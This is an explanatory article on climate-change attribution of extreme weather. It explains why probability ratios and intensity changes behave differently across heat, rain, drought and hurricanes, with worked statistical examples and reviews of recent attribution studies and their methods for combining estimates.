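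The ratio is constant only for an exact power law. If rainfall has an exponential tail that starts from zero, today's T-year storm has a counterfactual exceedance probability of T^(−k), so PR = T^(k − 1). With 10% more rain, the ratio is 1.6 for a 100-year storm and 2.0 for a 1,000-year storm. For a GEV with a positive shape, the rare-event formula gives

PR = [kT^ξ + (k − 1)(ξμ₀/σ₀ − 1)]^(1/ξ) / T

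The probability ratio approaches k^(1/ξ) as the return period T grows, where k is the factor by which intensity has increased and ξ is the shape parameter. In a hypothetical case with a shape parameter of 0.2, a scale parameter equal to 0.3 times the location parameter and 10% more rain, the ratio is 1.52 for today's 100-year storm and 1.55 for today's 1,000-year storm, with a limit of 1.61.

A heavy tail therefore keeps the FAR below 1 under scaling. Kiriliouk and Naveau compare two power-law tails with a shape of 0.2, one stretched by a factor of 1.5 relative to the other. The FAR levels off below 1 as events become more extreme, because even a very rare event in the factual climate remains possible in the counterfactual one. They put the plateau at around 0.7. The formula gives a limit of 1 − 1/1.5⁵, or 0.87, but the FAR approaches it slowly and first passes 0.7 at a threshold of about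 nine scale units. In their other example, a bell curve that becomes warmer and more variable, the FAR rises to 1.

The difference between a FAR near 1 for heat and a much lower FAR for rain may reflect the shapes of the two distributions' tails more than the strength of the human influence on each.

### Why the two measures agree in direction

If a cause makes an event of a given size more likely, it cannot also make events of that rarity weaker. The proof assumes only that the counterfactual exceedance curve is continuous and strictly decreasing.

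An event of size x has probability p₁ = S₁(x) today. The event with that same probability in the counterfactual climate has size x₀, so S₀(x₀) = p₁.

1. The probability ratio is above 1 exactly when p₁ > S₀(x).
2. Since p₁ = S₀(x₀), this is the same as S₀(x₀) > S₀(x).
3. Because S₀ is strictly falling, a higher probability means a smaller event, so x₀ < x.
4. The intensity change is x − x₀, which is therefore positive.

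Each step also works backwards, and the same argument with the inequalities reversed proves the result for ratios below 1. A ratio of 1 corresponds to an intensity change of zero. If the counterfactual climate could not have produced the event, the ratio is infinite, but x₀ still exists and the intensity change is positive and finite.

The condition that the curve falls strictly matters. If no counterfactual event has a size between 50 and 60, the curve is flat over that stretch, and the return level for that probability could be any size in it. An event of size 60 could then have a ratio of 1 and an apparent intensity change of anything up to 10. Counts from a limited number of simulated years form a staircase with many short flat stretches, so small mismatches of this kind are expected.

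Published pairs of numbers may also deviate slightly from the rule. World Weather Attribution combines each measure separately across its data sets, so the two results might not match any single pair of curves. Haufs and colleagues propose combining the fitted parameters first and calculating both measures from the result, which keeps them consistent.

### When the curves cross

The proof applies to one point on the curve at a time. If the cause changes the spread as well as the location, the factual and counterfactual curves can cross, and the effect reverses direction at the crossing.

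In another constructed example, the temperature of the hottest day of the year follows a bell curve. Its mean rises from 35°C to 36°C, but its standard deviation falls from 2°C to 1.6°C.

| Today's return period | Temperature today | Intensity change | Probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 38.1°C | +0.5°C | 1.6 |
| 100 years | 39.7°C | +0.1°C | 1.1 |
| 161 years | 40.0°C | 0 | 1 |
| 1,000 years | 40.9°C | −0.2°C | 0.7 |
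| 10,000 years | 42.0°C | −0.5°C | 0.4 |

Both measures change direction at 40°C. A study of a 38°C day would find that the cause had made it hotter and more likely, while a study of a 42°C day in the same city would find that the cause had made it cooler and less likely. Both would be right, but neither result would describe the whole curve. The ratio in the first row and the intensity change in the fourth describe different events, so someone who combined them might wrongly conclude that hot days had become more likely but less hot.

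For two bell curves, or two GEVs with the same shape, the crossing point is where an event lies equally many spread units above both locations:

x* = (μ₁σ₀ − μ₀σ₁) / (σ₀ − σ₁)

Here σ₀ and σ₁ are the counterfactual and factual spreads. In a pure shift the spreads are equal, so the denominator is zero and the curves never cross. In the scale model the curves cross at zero, and rainfall can't go below that. Both standard models therefore exclude a reversal by assumption, so an analyst who uses either won't find one even if it exists in the real climate.

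Philip and colleagues note that researchers can let location and scale change independently, but this adds a second trend to estimate and widens the uncertainty. A greater spread is often harmless when studying high extremes, because the crossing then lies on the low side. In Kiriliouk and Naveau's warmer and more variable climate, it lies at least two standard deviations below the counterfactual mean, well away from heatwave temperatures.

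Even without a crossing, a single probability ratio and intensity change may describe the curve badly. Kiriliouk and Naveau also consider a change of shape from 0.1 to 0.3 with the same scale. By the tail formula, an event of 5 scale units is 2.7 times as likely under the new shape and 1.4 units larger than an equally rare event under the old one. An event of 20 units is 90 times as likely and 11 units larger. When the shape changes, the intensity change depends on rarity, as the ratio does, so it loses the advantage of being constant that it has under a pure shift.

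### Whose 100-year event?

"The 100-year event" may mean the event with a 1% yearly chance today or the one that had a 1% yearly chance in the counterfactual climate. With a normal tail and a shift of one standard deviation, today's 100-year event had a 0.044% yearly chance in the counterfactual climate, a ratio of 23. The counterfactual climate's 100-year event now has a 9.2% yearly chance, a ratio of 9. The two ratios describe the same change in climate at different thresholds, and they would be equal if the tail were exponential.

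The choice of return period affects the intensity change less. It makes no difference under a pure shift, and under scaling it changes the amount but not the percentage. Suppose every storm becomes 10% heavier. A storm that brings 220 mm today would have brought 200 mm in the counterfactual climate, so the difference at today's return period is 20 mm. If we instead use the return period that a 220 mm storm has in the counterfactual climate, the factual climate produces 242 mm, and the difference is 22 mm. The percentage also needs a stated base, because 20 mm is 10% of the counterfactual storm but about 9% of the actual one.

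When the spread of the distribution changes, the intensity change depends on the return period, even for temperature. Suppose that the hottest day has a mean of 35°C and a standard deviation of 2°C in the counterfactual climate, and 36°C and 2.4°C in the factual one. A 41°C day then has a return period of 741 years in the counterfactual climate and 54 years in the factual one. The intensity change is 1.8°C for a 54-year event and 2.2°C for a 741-year event.

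Fixing today's return period has a practical advantage, because an event that has happened always has one. If the event is above the counterfactual upper limit, it has no counterfactual return period to fix instead.

Today's return period also lets researchers use climate models that run too hot or too wet. van Oldenborgh and colleagues don't look for the observed temperature in the model. They estimate the event's return period from observations, find the model's own event with that return period in the current climate, and use its size as the threshold. They found that correcting the model's location instead could push the event above the model's upper limit. Haufs and colleagues write the same procedure as a formula, which in the notation used here is

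PR = p₁ / S₀(x₁(1/p₁))

The ratio now depends on the event's rarity instead of its measured size, so the estimated return period must be roughly correct. For a tail with a shape parameter of −0.2 and a shift of one scale unit, raising the estimated return period from 100 to 200 years raises the ratio from 33 to 74. For an exponential tail with the same shift, the ratio stays at 2.7. The intensity change stays at one scale unit in both cases.

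## Why do heat, rain and storms look so different under the two measures?

The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* from 2021 gives both measures for heat, rain and drought over the world's land. It defines events by how rare they were in 1850–1900, which represents a climate without human influence. After 1°C of global warming, hot days that used to occur once in 10 years on average are 2.8 times as frequent, and those that used to occur once in 50 years are 4.8 times as frequent, yet hot days of either rarity are 1.2°C hotter. Daily rainfall that used to occur once in 10 years is 1.3 times as frequent, and the amount that now falls once in 10 years is 6.7% heavier.

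Studies of actual disasters often give much larger ratios. World Weather Attribution studied the June 2026 heatwave in Western Europe in *Fossil fuel emissions have rapidly worsened European heatwaves* (2026) and the drought of the same year in *Increasingly hot Europe faces more Severe Droughts* (2026). Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues analysed 213 heatwaves from around the world in *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (2025). UN Ghana (2026), the United Nations office in Ghana, published World Weather Attribution's results for the rain that flooded coastal West Africa in June 2026.

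| Event | Source | Compared with | Probability ratio | Intensity change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year hot day, global land | IPCC | 1850–1900 | 2.8 (1.8–3.2) | +1.2°C |
| 50-year hot day, global land | IPCC | 1850–1900 | 4.8 (2.3–6.4) | +1.2°C |
| 10-year daily rainfall, global land | IPCC | 1850–1900 | 1.3 (1.2–1.4) | +6.7% |
| 10-year soil drought, drying regions | IPCC | 1850–1900 | 1.7 (0.7–4.1) | 0.3 standard deviations drier |
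| Western Europe, June 2026, days | World Weather Attribution | 2003 | about 10 | +2°C |
| Western Europe, June 2026, nights | World Weather Attribution | 2003 | over 100 | +1.3°C |
| Median heatwave, 2000–2009 | Quilcaille and colleagues | 1850–1900 | about 20 | +1.4°C |
| Median heatwave, 2010–2019 | Quilcaille and colleagues | 1850–1900 | about 200 | +1.7°C |
| West African rain, June 2026 | UN Ghana | pre-industrial | about 5 | +4% (models) to +23% (records) |
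| Evaporative demand, western Europe, 2026 | World Weather Attribution | 1.4°C cooler | about 80 | +7% |
| Evaporative demand, eastern Europe, 2026 | World Weather Attribution | 1.4°C cooler | about 40 | +8% |

The IPCC's ranges cover 5–95% of its climate models. The rows span different amounts of warming, so the ratios don't rank the events by how much climate change mattered. The percentages for rainfall (6.7%) and evaporative demand (7%) are almost the same, but the ratio is 1.3 for rainfall and 80 for evaporative demand.

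### Hot days are close together, heavy rains are far apart

The IPCC's two heat figures imply that a very rare hot day is only slightly hotter than a rare one. A hot day that used to occur once in 50 years now occurs 4.8 times in 50 years, or about once a decade. Today's once-a-decade hot day is 1.2°C hotter than the old once-a-decade day. The old 50-year day must therefore have been only about 1.2°C hotter than the old once-a-decade day, so 1.2°C of extra heat was enough to make it a once-a-decade event. This inference is rough because the figures are medians over many models and places.

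Heavy rains differ from each other much more than hot extremes do. The power-law conversion, PR = k^a, fits the IPCC's rainfall figures with an exponent of about 4. If the factor by which rainfall increases is raised to the fourth power, the results at 1, 1.5, 2 and 4°C of warming are 1.3, 1.5, 1.7 and 2.9, compared with the IPCC's ratios of 1.3, 1.5, 1.7 and 2.7. If the same tail continues further out, the old 50-year storm brought about 50% more rain than the old 10-year storm, since 5^(1/4) is 1.5. The 6.7% added by 1°C of warming is only about a seventh of that difference.

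Soil drought lies between the two. The IPCC expresses its intensity change in standard deviations, so the figure already accounts for the spread between years. If soil moisture follows a bell curve, drying of 0.3 standard deviations makes years as dry as the driest tenth 1.6 times as frequent, close to the IPCC's figure of 1.7.

Unlike the intensity change, the frequency ratio also has an upper limit. The IPCC counts the years in which the threshold is passed, so a 10-year event can become at most 10 times as frequent. Between 2°C and 4°C of warming, the intensity change of the 10-year hot day nearly doubles, from 2.6°C to 5.1°C. Its ratio rises only from 5.6 to 9.4, because at 4°C a day that hot already occurs in almost every year. The ratio for the 50-year day, which can reach 50, rises from 13.9 to 39.2.

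All these figures are for single grid boxes of a climate model, and the heat and rain figures are for single days. Disaster studies usually average over a region and several days, and they select unusually severe events. Both choices tend to raise the ratios for heat above the IPCC's.

### Days and nights in June 2026

In June 2026 a stationary high-pressure system drew hot air from North Africa over Western Europe. France had its hottest day on record twice in a row, and the UK provisionally reached 37.7°C, more than 2°C above its previous June record. Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026) reports that World Weather Attribution analysed the hottest three-day spells of June, separately for days and nights, across France, the UK, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Denmark and parts of Italy, Norway, Spain and Sweden. The group compared today's climate, which is 1.4°C warmer than the pre-industrial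 one, with the climates of 2003 and 1976, which were 0.6°C and 1.1°C cooler than today's. Severe heatwaves struck Europe in both years.

A similar June heatwave would have been about 2°C cooler by day and 1.3°C cooler by night in 2003. The globe has warmed by 0.6°C since then, so the heatwave days warmed roughly three times as fast as the globe and the nights roughly twice as fast, as World Weather Attribution reports. The days changed more in intensity, but the nights changed more in frequency, because the odds of such days rose about tenfold and the odds of such nights rose more than a hundredfold.

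The two results are compatible if the exceedance curve is much steeper for nights than for days. The average steepness of each curve is ln PR divided by the intensity change, which gives ln 10 / 2 = 1.15 per degree for days and at least ln 100 / 1.3 = 3.5 per degree for nights. Each degree of local warming therefore multiplied the probability by about 3 for days and by at least about 35 for nights.

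The curve can be steeper for nights because night temperatures vary less from year to year, or because the nights of June 2026 were further out in the tail. The constructed figures below show how large each difference would have to be to explain the steeper curve on its own. They use a GEV tail with a shape of −0.2 for both days and nights, and set the ratio for nights at exactly 100.

| | Days | Nights |
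|---|---|---|
| Scale parameter, if both were 100-year events in 2026 | 2.7°C | 1.1°C |
| Return period in 2026, if both have a scale parameter of 2°C | 21 years | 2,100 years |

A difference in spread alone could explain the headline results if hot spells varied about two and a half times as much by day as by night, as could a difference in rarity alone if the nights were a hundred times as rare as the days. A smaller spread at night is plausible, because cloud and dry soil affect afternoon temperatures more than night-time ones, but the results also fit rarity alone or a mixture of both. Distinguishing between these explanations requires the return period and the spread for each series.

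The same tail also gives results for 1976. With 3.5°C less heat, the daytime spell would have been about 180 times less likely than today. With 2.4°C less, the night-time spell would have been above the tail's upper limit, where the probability is zero, so its ratio would be infinite. World Weather Attribution calls the 2026 temperatures "virtually impossible" for a June in the climate of 1976. Moving the comparison from 2003 back to 1976 raises the ratio for nights from about 100 to infinity, but raises the intensity change only from 1.3°C to 2.4°C.

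News reports differed on the ratio. St. John (2026), in *Europe is warming twice as fast as the rest of the planet*, an Associated Press story, put the heat at 200 times as likely as 20 years earlier, without separating days from nights. The temperature differences in the story match World Weather Attribution's exactly. The factor-of-two discrepancy in the ratio corresponds to only 0.2°C at the steepness calculated for the nights. St. John also notes that the rapid study had not been peer reviewed, although its methods had.

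The choice of month also matters. June is warming faster than any other month across large parts of Western Europe. It isn't normally the hottest month, so temperatures that would be extraordinary in June are less so in July or August. World Weather Attribution describes the 2026 heat as virtually impossible for June in 1976 but "highly unlikely" for any time of year. A study of the hottest three days of the year would have treated the same heat as less extreme, and would probably have found smaller ratios.

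### A tenfold rise from 0.3°C

Quilcaille and colleagues started with 226 heatwaves from 2000 to 2023 in EM-DAT, an international disaster database, and dropped 13 that failed their statistical checks or could not be used later in the analysis. For each remaining heatwave, they averaged the temperature over the reported place and dates. They then used World Weather Attribution's approach to estimate how the heatwave's probability and intensity had changed since 1850–1900.

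Climate change made all 213 heatwaves hotter and more likely. It added between 0.3°C, for a heatwave in Pakistan in June 2000, and 2.9°C, for the 2021 heatwave in the US Pacific Northwest. The lowest probability ratio was 1.22, for India in May 2006, and 55 heatwaves had ratios of at least 10,000, which the researchers equate with "virtually impossible" without human influence. The intensity changes therefore varied about tenfold, while the ratios varied more than 8,000-fold.

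The median ratio rose from about 20 in the 2000s to about 200 in the 2010s, while the median intensity change rose from 1.36°C to 1.68°C. Under the conversion rule, an extra third of a degree would not be enough to raise the ratio tenfold. If the heatwaves of the 2000s had an exponential tail, that increase would have raised the ratio from 20 to about 40. With a bounded tail with a shape of −0.2, the ratio would have risen to just under 60.

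The rest of the increase probably came from differences between the heatwaves. The later decade may have had more very rare events, or more events in places where temperatures vary little from year to year. The median ratio and the median intensity change may also come from different heatwaves. Quilcaille and colleagues warn that natural variability strongly affects the trend in the ratios. The trend in intensity changes is steadier, with the median reaching 2.2°C for 2020–2023, in line with global warming of more than 0.2°C per decade and faster warming over land.

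The sample is biased toward countries that report heatwaves as disasters. Only nine of the 226 reported heatwaves were in Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean, because many countries there rarely report them this way. The medians therefore describe only heatwaves that were recorded in a database.

### One drought, three ratios

Climate change can affect the components of a drought very differently. World Weather Attribution analysed rainfall, soil moisture and potential evapotranspiration in the European drought of 2026. Potential evapotranspiration, or evaporative demand, is the amount of water that the air would draw from soil and plants if the supply were unlimited.

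In western Europe, the April–June rainfall was a 1-in-25-year low, but neither observations nor models showed a long-term change, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1. Evaporative demand as high as in those months had become about 80 times as likely. Soil moisture, which depends on both, had a ratio of about 5. How much more likely climate change made the drought therefore depends on whether drought is measured by rainfall, evaporative demand or soil moisture.

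The ratio of 80 comes with an increase in evaporative demand of only 7%. The spring total is large and varies little in proportion. The western total was a 50-year event in 2026, and a ratio of 80 makes it a 4,000-year event in a climate 1.4°C cooler. If the totals follow a bell curve, those two return periods are 1.4 standard deviations apart. One standard deviation would then be about 5% of the total, so a 7% increase is large compared with the usual variation. In eastern Europe, where an 8% increase turned a 200-year event into a 5-year event, the same calculation also gives a standard deviation of about 5%. Rainfall varies far more in proportion to its total, so a similar percentage increase barely changes the odds of an extreme.

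Percentages are therefore a poor guide when comparing different kinds of events. An intensity change in standard deviations, like the IPCC's for soil drought, is easier to compare but harder for a farmer to use. World Weather Attribution also expressed the change in drought categories. The combination of low rainfall and high evaporative demand counted as "exceptional" drought in the west and "extreme" drought in the east. Equally rare conditions in the cooler climate would have been "severe" in the west and "moderate" in the east, two categories milder in each case.

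The ceiling on ratios also applies to the group's projections. Another 1.4°C of warming would make the western evaporative demand about 10 times as likely as it is now, but the eastern demand only about twice as likely. The eastern event already happens every five years, so it could become at most five times as frequent.

### Rain in West Africa

Rain on coastal West Africa between 20 and 22 June 2026 caused floods that killed nearly 100 people in Ghana, Togo and Côte d'Ivoire. World Weather Attribution (2026) used observations and climate models to study the highest three-day rainfall total over the coastal region. According to UN Ghana, the study found that climate change made such rain about 5 times as likely, so that it is now expected every 2 to 4 years instead of every 10 to 20.

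Historical records show an increase in intensity of up to 23%, and climate models show at least 4%. If the fivefold ratio corresponds to the 23% increase, the power-law formula gives an exponent of nearly 8. With that exponent, a 4% increase would make the rain only 1.4 times as likely. The exponent is twice the one that fits the IPCC's figures, which is not surprising because a three-day total over a whole coast varies less than one day's rain in one grid box.

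### Hurricanes add a second kind of frequency

For heat and rain, analysts can take the highest value in each year. Many places have no hurricane at all in most years, so the yearly chance of extreme winds depends on how many hurricanes arrive as well as on how strong they are. If λ is the average number of hurricanes a year and S(x) is the chance that any one of them has winds of at least x, the yearly chance of such a hurricane is roughly λS(x) when it is small. Suppose a cause multiplies the number of hurricanes by r and the winds of each one by k. Then

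PR = r × S₀(x/k) / S₀(x)

In a constructed example, there are 20% fewer hurricanes, each has 5% stronger winds, and the tail of the wind-speed distribution is a power law with an exponent of 10. The stronger winds alone would give a ratio of 1.05¹⁰, or 1.6, but the smaller number of storms reduces it to 1.3. The 100-year wind speed rises by only 2.7%, although each storm is 5% stronger. With about 39% fewer storms, the ratio would be 1 and the 100-year wind speed would not change.

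Some of the best-known storm results describe the change in one storm, such as the 20–38% of extra rain in Hurricane Harvey in 2017. A statement that climate change made a hurricane 5% stronger is therefore not necessarily an intensity change at a fixed return period. The IPCC projects, with high confidence, that the strongest tropical cyclones will have higher peak winds and that a larger proportion of cyclones will reach Category 4 or 5. The number of Category 4 and 5 cyclones will not necessarily rise, because the total number of cyclones could fall.

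### Confidence does not follow the size of the ratio

VX News' *National Academies of Science, Engineering, and Medicine Attributes Extreme Weather* (2026) describes a chart in the National Academies' July 2026 report that plots confidence in attributing specific events against general understanding of how climate change affects each type of event. Extreme heat ranks highest on both, followed by extreme cold and large-scale heavy rain. Droughts, tropical cyclones and wildfires are in the middle, followed by snow and ice storms and large mid-latitude storms. Severe thunderstorms and tornadoes rank lowest. Global models do not simulate them adequately, and records of them are incomplete.

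Accounts of the report differ on hurricanes. In Smiley, Singh and colleagues' *How do scientists know if climate change made a heat wave*, four members of the committee say confidence is "relatively high" in climate change's contribution to tropical cyclones. Eos' *We're getting better at knowing when climate change is to blame* reports that scientists still have low confidence in attributing specific hurricanes or typhoons. The accounts may refer to different properties of a storm. Smiley and colleagues use Harvey's rainfall as their example, and extra rain follows fairly directly from warmer, moister air. Changes in how often such a storm forms and reaches land are harder to establish.

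High confidence and a large ratio often go together for heat, because the warming is large compared with the natural spread of temperatures. But a smaller ratio can be more certain than a larger one. The IPCC's ratio for heavy rain is only 1.3, but its range of 1.2 to 1.4 leaves little doubt that the odds have risen. The ratio for soil drought is 1.7, but its range of 0.7 to 4.1 includes the possibility that such droughts have become rarer.

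Even when a type of event ranks high, the result for an individual case can still be unclear. Nine named storms brought extreme rain to Spain, Portugal and Morocco in January and February 2026. Down To Earth's *What led to extreme rain that deluged the Western Mediterranean* (2026) reports that the heaviest rain had become more intense in observations, but that climate models did not reproduce the trend. Floods in north-east India killed at least 99 people in Assam the same year, and World Weather Attribution's *Flood impacts in Assam driven by high exposure and structural vulnerability* (2026) describes the rainfall trends as "uncertain" in its full title.

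## Which measure can be estimated more reliably?

Confidence can also differ between the two measures of a single event. Under the shift model, the intensity change is the local trend multiplied by the amount of global warming. The probability ratio depends on the same trend, the spread and tail shape of the distribution, and the size of the event, and an error in any of these carries over into the ratio.

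In a constructed example, the hottest day of the year has an exponential tail with a spread of 0.5°C, and warming has shifted it by 1.5°C, give or take 0.3°C. The intensity change is therefore 1.2 to 1.8°C. The probability ratio is e^(shift/spread), so it could be from e^2.4 to e^3.6, or about 11 to 37.

Part of this contrast is a matter of scale. The natural logarithm of the ratio is 3 ± 0.6, the same 20% relative error as the shift. If analysts knew the tail exactly, both measures would be equally reliable, but they have to estimate it from a limited number of yearly maxima. The table keeps the shift at 1.5°C and varies only the tail, for an event with a 100-year return period today.

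| Assumed tail | Intensity change | Probability ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Spread 0.5°C, exponential | 1.5°C | 20 |
| Spread 0.6°C, exponential | 1.5°C | 12 |
| Spread 0.4°C, exponential | 1.5°C | 43 |
| Spread 0.5°C, shape +0.1 | 1.5°C | 5.7 |
| Spread 0.5°C, shape −0.1 | 1.5°C | about 630 |
| Spread 0.5°C, shape −0.2 | 1.5°C | infinite |

Philip and colleagues consider all of these shapes well within the physically reasonable range, and a short record may not distinguish them. Haufs and colleagues simulated rainfall with an unbounded tail and a true ratio of about 2.6. When they used a single 75-year climate model run, the 95% interval for the ratio had an infinite upper end about a quarter of the time. This happens because a fitted tail can look bounded by chance, which can make the ratio infinite but leaves the intensity change finite.

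In their 2024 paper on combining evidence, Otto and colleagues give two further reasons to trust the intensity change more. An unprecedented event may come from different physical processes than the milder extremes that make up most of the record, so the fitted tail may not apply to it. The usual fitting method also gives biased return periods when records are short, which biases the ratio.

In studies of several sites, the assumption about how much extremes coincide adds to the uncertainty. Li and Castro-Camilo compared three statistical models on climate-model output for Europe and the United States. The model that assumes extremes at different sites stay linked, however severe they become, tended to inflate attribution results.

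The intensity change loses some of its advantage if the shift model is wrong. *A spatio-temporal statistical framework for heatwave attribution under climate change* (2026) fitted summer temperature maxima in one region and found that they rose with global temperature while their spread appeared to shrink. If the spread changes, the intensity change also depends on the spread and on the return period.

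### Why the FAR saturates and some studies report only a lower bound

All large ratios have FARs close to 1, so the FAR makes them look more precise than they are. Ratios of 11 and 37 become FARs of 0.91 and 0.97, and even the ratios in the table, which run from 5.7 to infinity, become FARs between 0.82 and 1. The tail of a heat distribution usually has an upper limit, so the FAR of a sufficiently rare heat event is close to 1 even if the warming was small.

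Li and Castro-Camilo interpret the FAR, with negative values set to zero, as the probability that human influence was necessary for the event, and the difference p₁ − p₀ as the probability that it was both necessary and sufficient. If warming raises the event's yearly chance from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the FAR is 0.999 but the difference is just under 0.01. The event would have been nearly impossible without the warming, but it is still unlikely in any given year.

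When the probability ratio is very large, its upper bound may depend mostly on the analysts' choices. For the 2023 heatwave in Madagascar, observations and climate models both showed that such heat had become far more likely, but their estimates of the increase differed by orders of magnitude. Some fits gave infinite values, which analysts had to replace with finite ones before averaging the results. World Weather Attribution's older practice of substituting 10,000 gave a combined ratio of 4,920, with a 95% interval of 860 to 30,000. Otto and colleagues instead chose each substitute based on the width of the finite part of the interval, and obtained 3,660, with an interval of 906 to 199,000.

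Changing the method moved the lower end by about 5% and made the upper end more than six times as large. Climate models also tend to underestimate the observed trend in extreme heat, so the true ratio could well be higher than the combined estimate. For both reasons, it makes sense to report only the lower bound, as World Weather Attribution did for Madagascar. Otto and colleagues had high confidence in a strong trend but low confidence in the exact ratio.

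### How World Weather Attribution combines its estimates

World Weather Attribution finds the 95% intervals for each data set by bootstrapping: resampling the data many times and refitting the distribution. It combines the ratios and the intensity changes separately, using the same steps for each. For ratios and percentage changes, it works with logarithms, whose errors are closer to a bell curve.

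1. For observations, analysts take a plain average. The data sets describe the same weather, so averaging them doesn't cancel out natural variability. The interval allows for that variability and for any disagreement between the data sets.
2. For climate models, analysts give more weight to the more precise estimates. Each model produces its own weather, so natural variability should partly cancel out. If the models differ by more than natural variability can explain, analysts add an allowance for model error.
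3. Analysts then combine the two results, again weighting them by precision. They also calculate an average with equal weights, because the models' results can look precise even if they all share an error.

The estimates need to refer to the same amount of warming. If a model has warmed by 1°C and the world by 1.2°C, analysts multiply a temperature shift by 1.2 and raise the ratio to the power of 1.2. In the constructed example, a shift of 1.5°C becomes 1.8°C and a ratio of 20 becomes 37. The rule for the ratio is exact for an exponential tail but approximate for most others.

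Analysts still have to judge which average to use and whether to combine the results at all. For the rain that flooded the Seine basin in 2016, observations and models agreed well. The group used the weighted average and concluded that such rain had become at least 40% more likely, and probably more than twice as likely. For Storm Friederike, which hit Europe in January 2018, observations showed a strong decline in storminess over land. The models did not reproduce this decline, probably because they left out changes in land-surface roughness, so the group gave no combined figure.

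### What Haufs and colleagues would change

Otto and colleagues chose precision weighting partly to avoid missing real effects, since an equally weighted average often has an interval too wide for the result to be significant. Haufs and colleagues argue that the intervals are still too wide. Adding independent climate models should narrow the combined interval, but the formula overstates the variance of the model average by a factor equal to the number of models. With ten models, the interval is about three times too wide. When the intervals are symmetric, the final step also doubles the variance. Because the weights depend on these variances, observations and models may also be weighted incorrectly. The same formulas combine the intensity changes, so those intervals should be too wide as well.

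Correcting the formulas is the simpler remedy. Haufs and colleagues' new method instead combines the fitted location, scale, shape and trend from all the data sets and accounts for the relationships between errors in these parameters. Analysts can then calculate both measures for any event size, return period or amount of warming, but results far outside the range of the data are unreliable.

Haufs and colleagues tested the methods on 1,000 simulated studies of extreme rainfall. Each study had two observational records, of 75 and 50 years, and ten climate models. The true ratio was 2.57, which corresponds to about 14% more rain. They measured the average length of the intervals in logarithms, and the third column of the table converts this to the upper end divided by the lower end.

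| Method | 95% intervals that contained the true ratio | Upper end ÷ lower end | Mean squared error of ln PR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 22 | 0.051 |
| Corrected formulas | 92.0% | 2.1 | 0.033 |
| Combined parameters, simpler bootstrap | 87.9% | 1.9 | 0.032 |
| Combined parameters, fuller bootstrap | 94.3% | 2.3 | 0.032 |

The original intervals always contained the true ratio, but only because they were so wide. The fuller bootstrap, which also simulates new data for each climate model, produced intervals that contained the true ratio at a rate closest to the intended 95%. In 39.2% of the simulated studies, the interval from observations had an infinite upper end. In those studies, the original and corrected methods gave the observations no weight, so the "combined" result came from the climate models alone.

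Haufs and colleagues acknowledge that the simulations somewhat favour the new method, because the data come from the same family of distributions that it assumes. Even so, a version of the corrected method that defines the event by its rarity in each model had the lowest error of all the methods, at 0.029, although only 91.4% of its intervals contained the true ratio. The simulations tested only the probability ratio, so they do not show how much the intervals for intensity changes would improve.

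### Storm Boris under both methods

In September 2024, Storm Boris brought four days of record rain to Central Europe. World Weather Attribution's *Climate change and high exposure increased costs and disruption to lives* reports that the floods directly affected almost two million people. The group's headline figures were a doubling of the rain's likelihood and a 7% increase in its intensity, but news outlets differed on which was a minimum. Common Dreams quotes a post in which the group called the rain twice as likely and at least 7% heavier, while ThePrint reports that it was at least twice as likely and 7% heavier.

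Haufs and colleagues reanalysed the storm with two observational data sets and ten climate models, comparing today's climate with one 1.3°C cooler. They report only logarithms of the ratio, which are converted to ratios in the table. The intensity changes are constructed using the tail from the simulations, which is close to the one fitted to the real rainfall. This calculation ignores any uncertainty in that tail.

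| Method | Probability ratio (95% interval) | Equivalent intensity change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 (0.5 to 9.4) | +6% (−9% to +35%) |
| Corrected formulas | 1.8 (1.3 to 3.1) | +8% (+4% to +17%) |
| Combined parameters, simpler bootstrap | 2.5 (1.6 to 6.4) | +13% (+6% to +29%) |
| Combined parameters, fuller bootstrap | 2.5 (1.3 to 11.5) | +13% (+4% to +39%) |

The result is statistically significant with the revised methods but not with the original one, where the interval includes a ratio of 1. This doesn't show that World Weather Attribution was wrong to announce a doubling, because Haufs and colleagues assembled their own data, and World Weather Attribution also bases its headlines on physical reasoning and other research.

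The significant result depends on the climate models. Observations alone gave a ratio of 1.2 or 1.3, depending on the method, and every interval included 1. If the models share an error in how Central European rainfall responds to warming, the narrower intervals would make a wrong answer look more certain.

### How the intensity change can be wrong

The same problem affects heat. Estimating an intensity change requires little more than the trend, but climate models often misjudge regional trends. They generally underestimate the trend in extreme heat, and they may leave out local influences, such as irrigation in India. If the models in the first constructed example gave a shift of 0.8°C instead of the true 1.5°C, the intensity change would be about half its true size, and better knowledge of the tail would not correct it. The ratio would also be wrong, at about 5 instead of 20.

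Trends fitted to observations may include natural variability. The fit counts any local change that coincides with global warming as part of the trend, even if a slow cycle in the Atlantic or Pacific caused it. Western Russia's rapid warming before 2010, for example, resembled an episode in the early twentieth century. Bootstrapping accounts for ordinary year-to-year variation, but a record that covers only one or two ocean cycles is too short to show reliably how much of the trend those cycles caused.

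A narrow interval for the intensity change shows that the data determine the trend well, not that human emissions caused the trend. Combining observations with models helps only if the two don't err in the same direction. When they clearly disagree, a combined figure for either measure would hide the disagreement.

### When only one measure is significant

Within a single shift or scale model, the two measures change in the same direction, so if one is significant, the other nearly always should be too. If 98% of the bootstrap fits have a positive trend, the same 98% will normally show an increase in both measures, although some ways of calculating the intervals can produce small mismatches.

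Combining the measures separately can break this link. In the constructed example below, both sources have exponential tails, and the last row weights them by precision without allowing for the disagreement between them.

| | Spread | Intensity change (95% interval) | Probability ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 0.5°C | 1.0°C (0.4 to 1.6) | 7.4 (2.2 to 25) |
| Source B | 1.0°C | 0.1°C (−0.3 to 0.5) | 1.1 (0.7 to 1.6) |
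| Combined | | 0.38°C (0.04 to 0.71) | 1.3 (0.9 to 2.0) |

The intensity change and the ratio are both significant in source A, and neither is significant in source B. When the two sources are combined, only the intensity change is significant, because source B has 69% of the weight for the intensity change and 90% for the ratio.

If only the intensity change is significant, the trend is probably fairly clear but the tail is too uncertain to give a useful ratio. This doesn't mean that climate change made the event hotter without making it more likely, and analysts can report the direction of the change with more confidence than the ratio. A result where only the ratio is significant is more suspicious, because the ratio depends on the same trend and on more assumptions. Analysts should then check the weights, any substitutes for infinite values and whether the spread has changed. Publishing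 only the significant measure would be misleading, because it gives two chances of finding an effect that isn't there.

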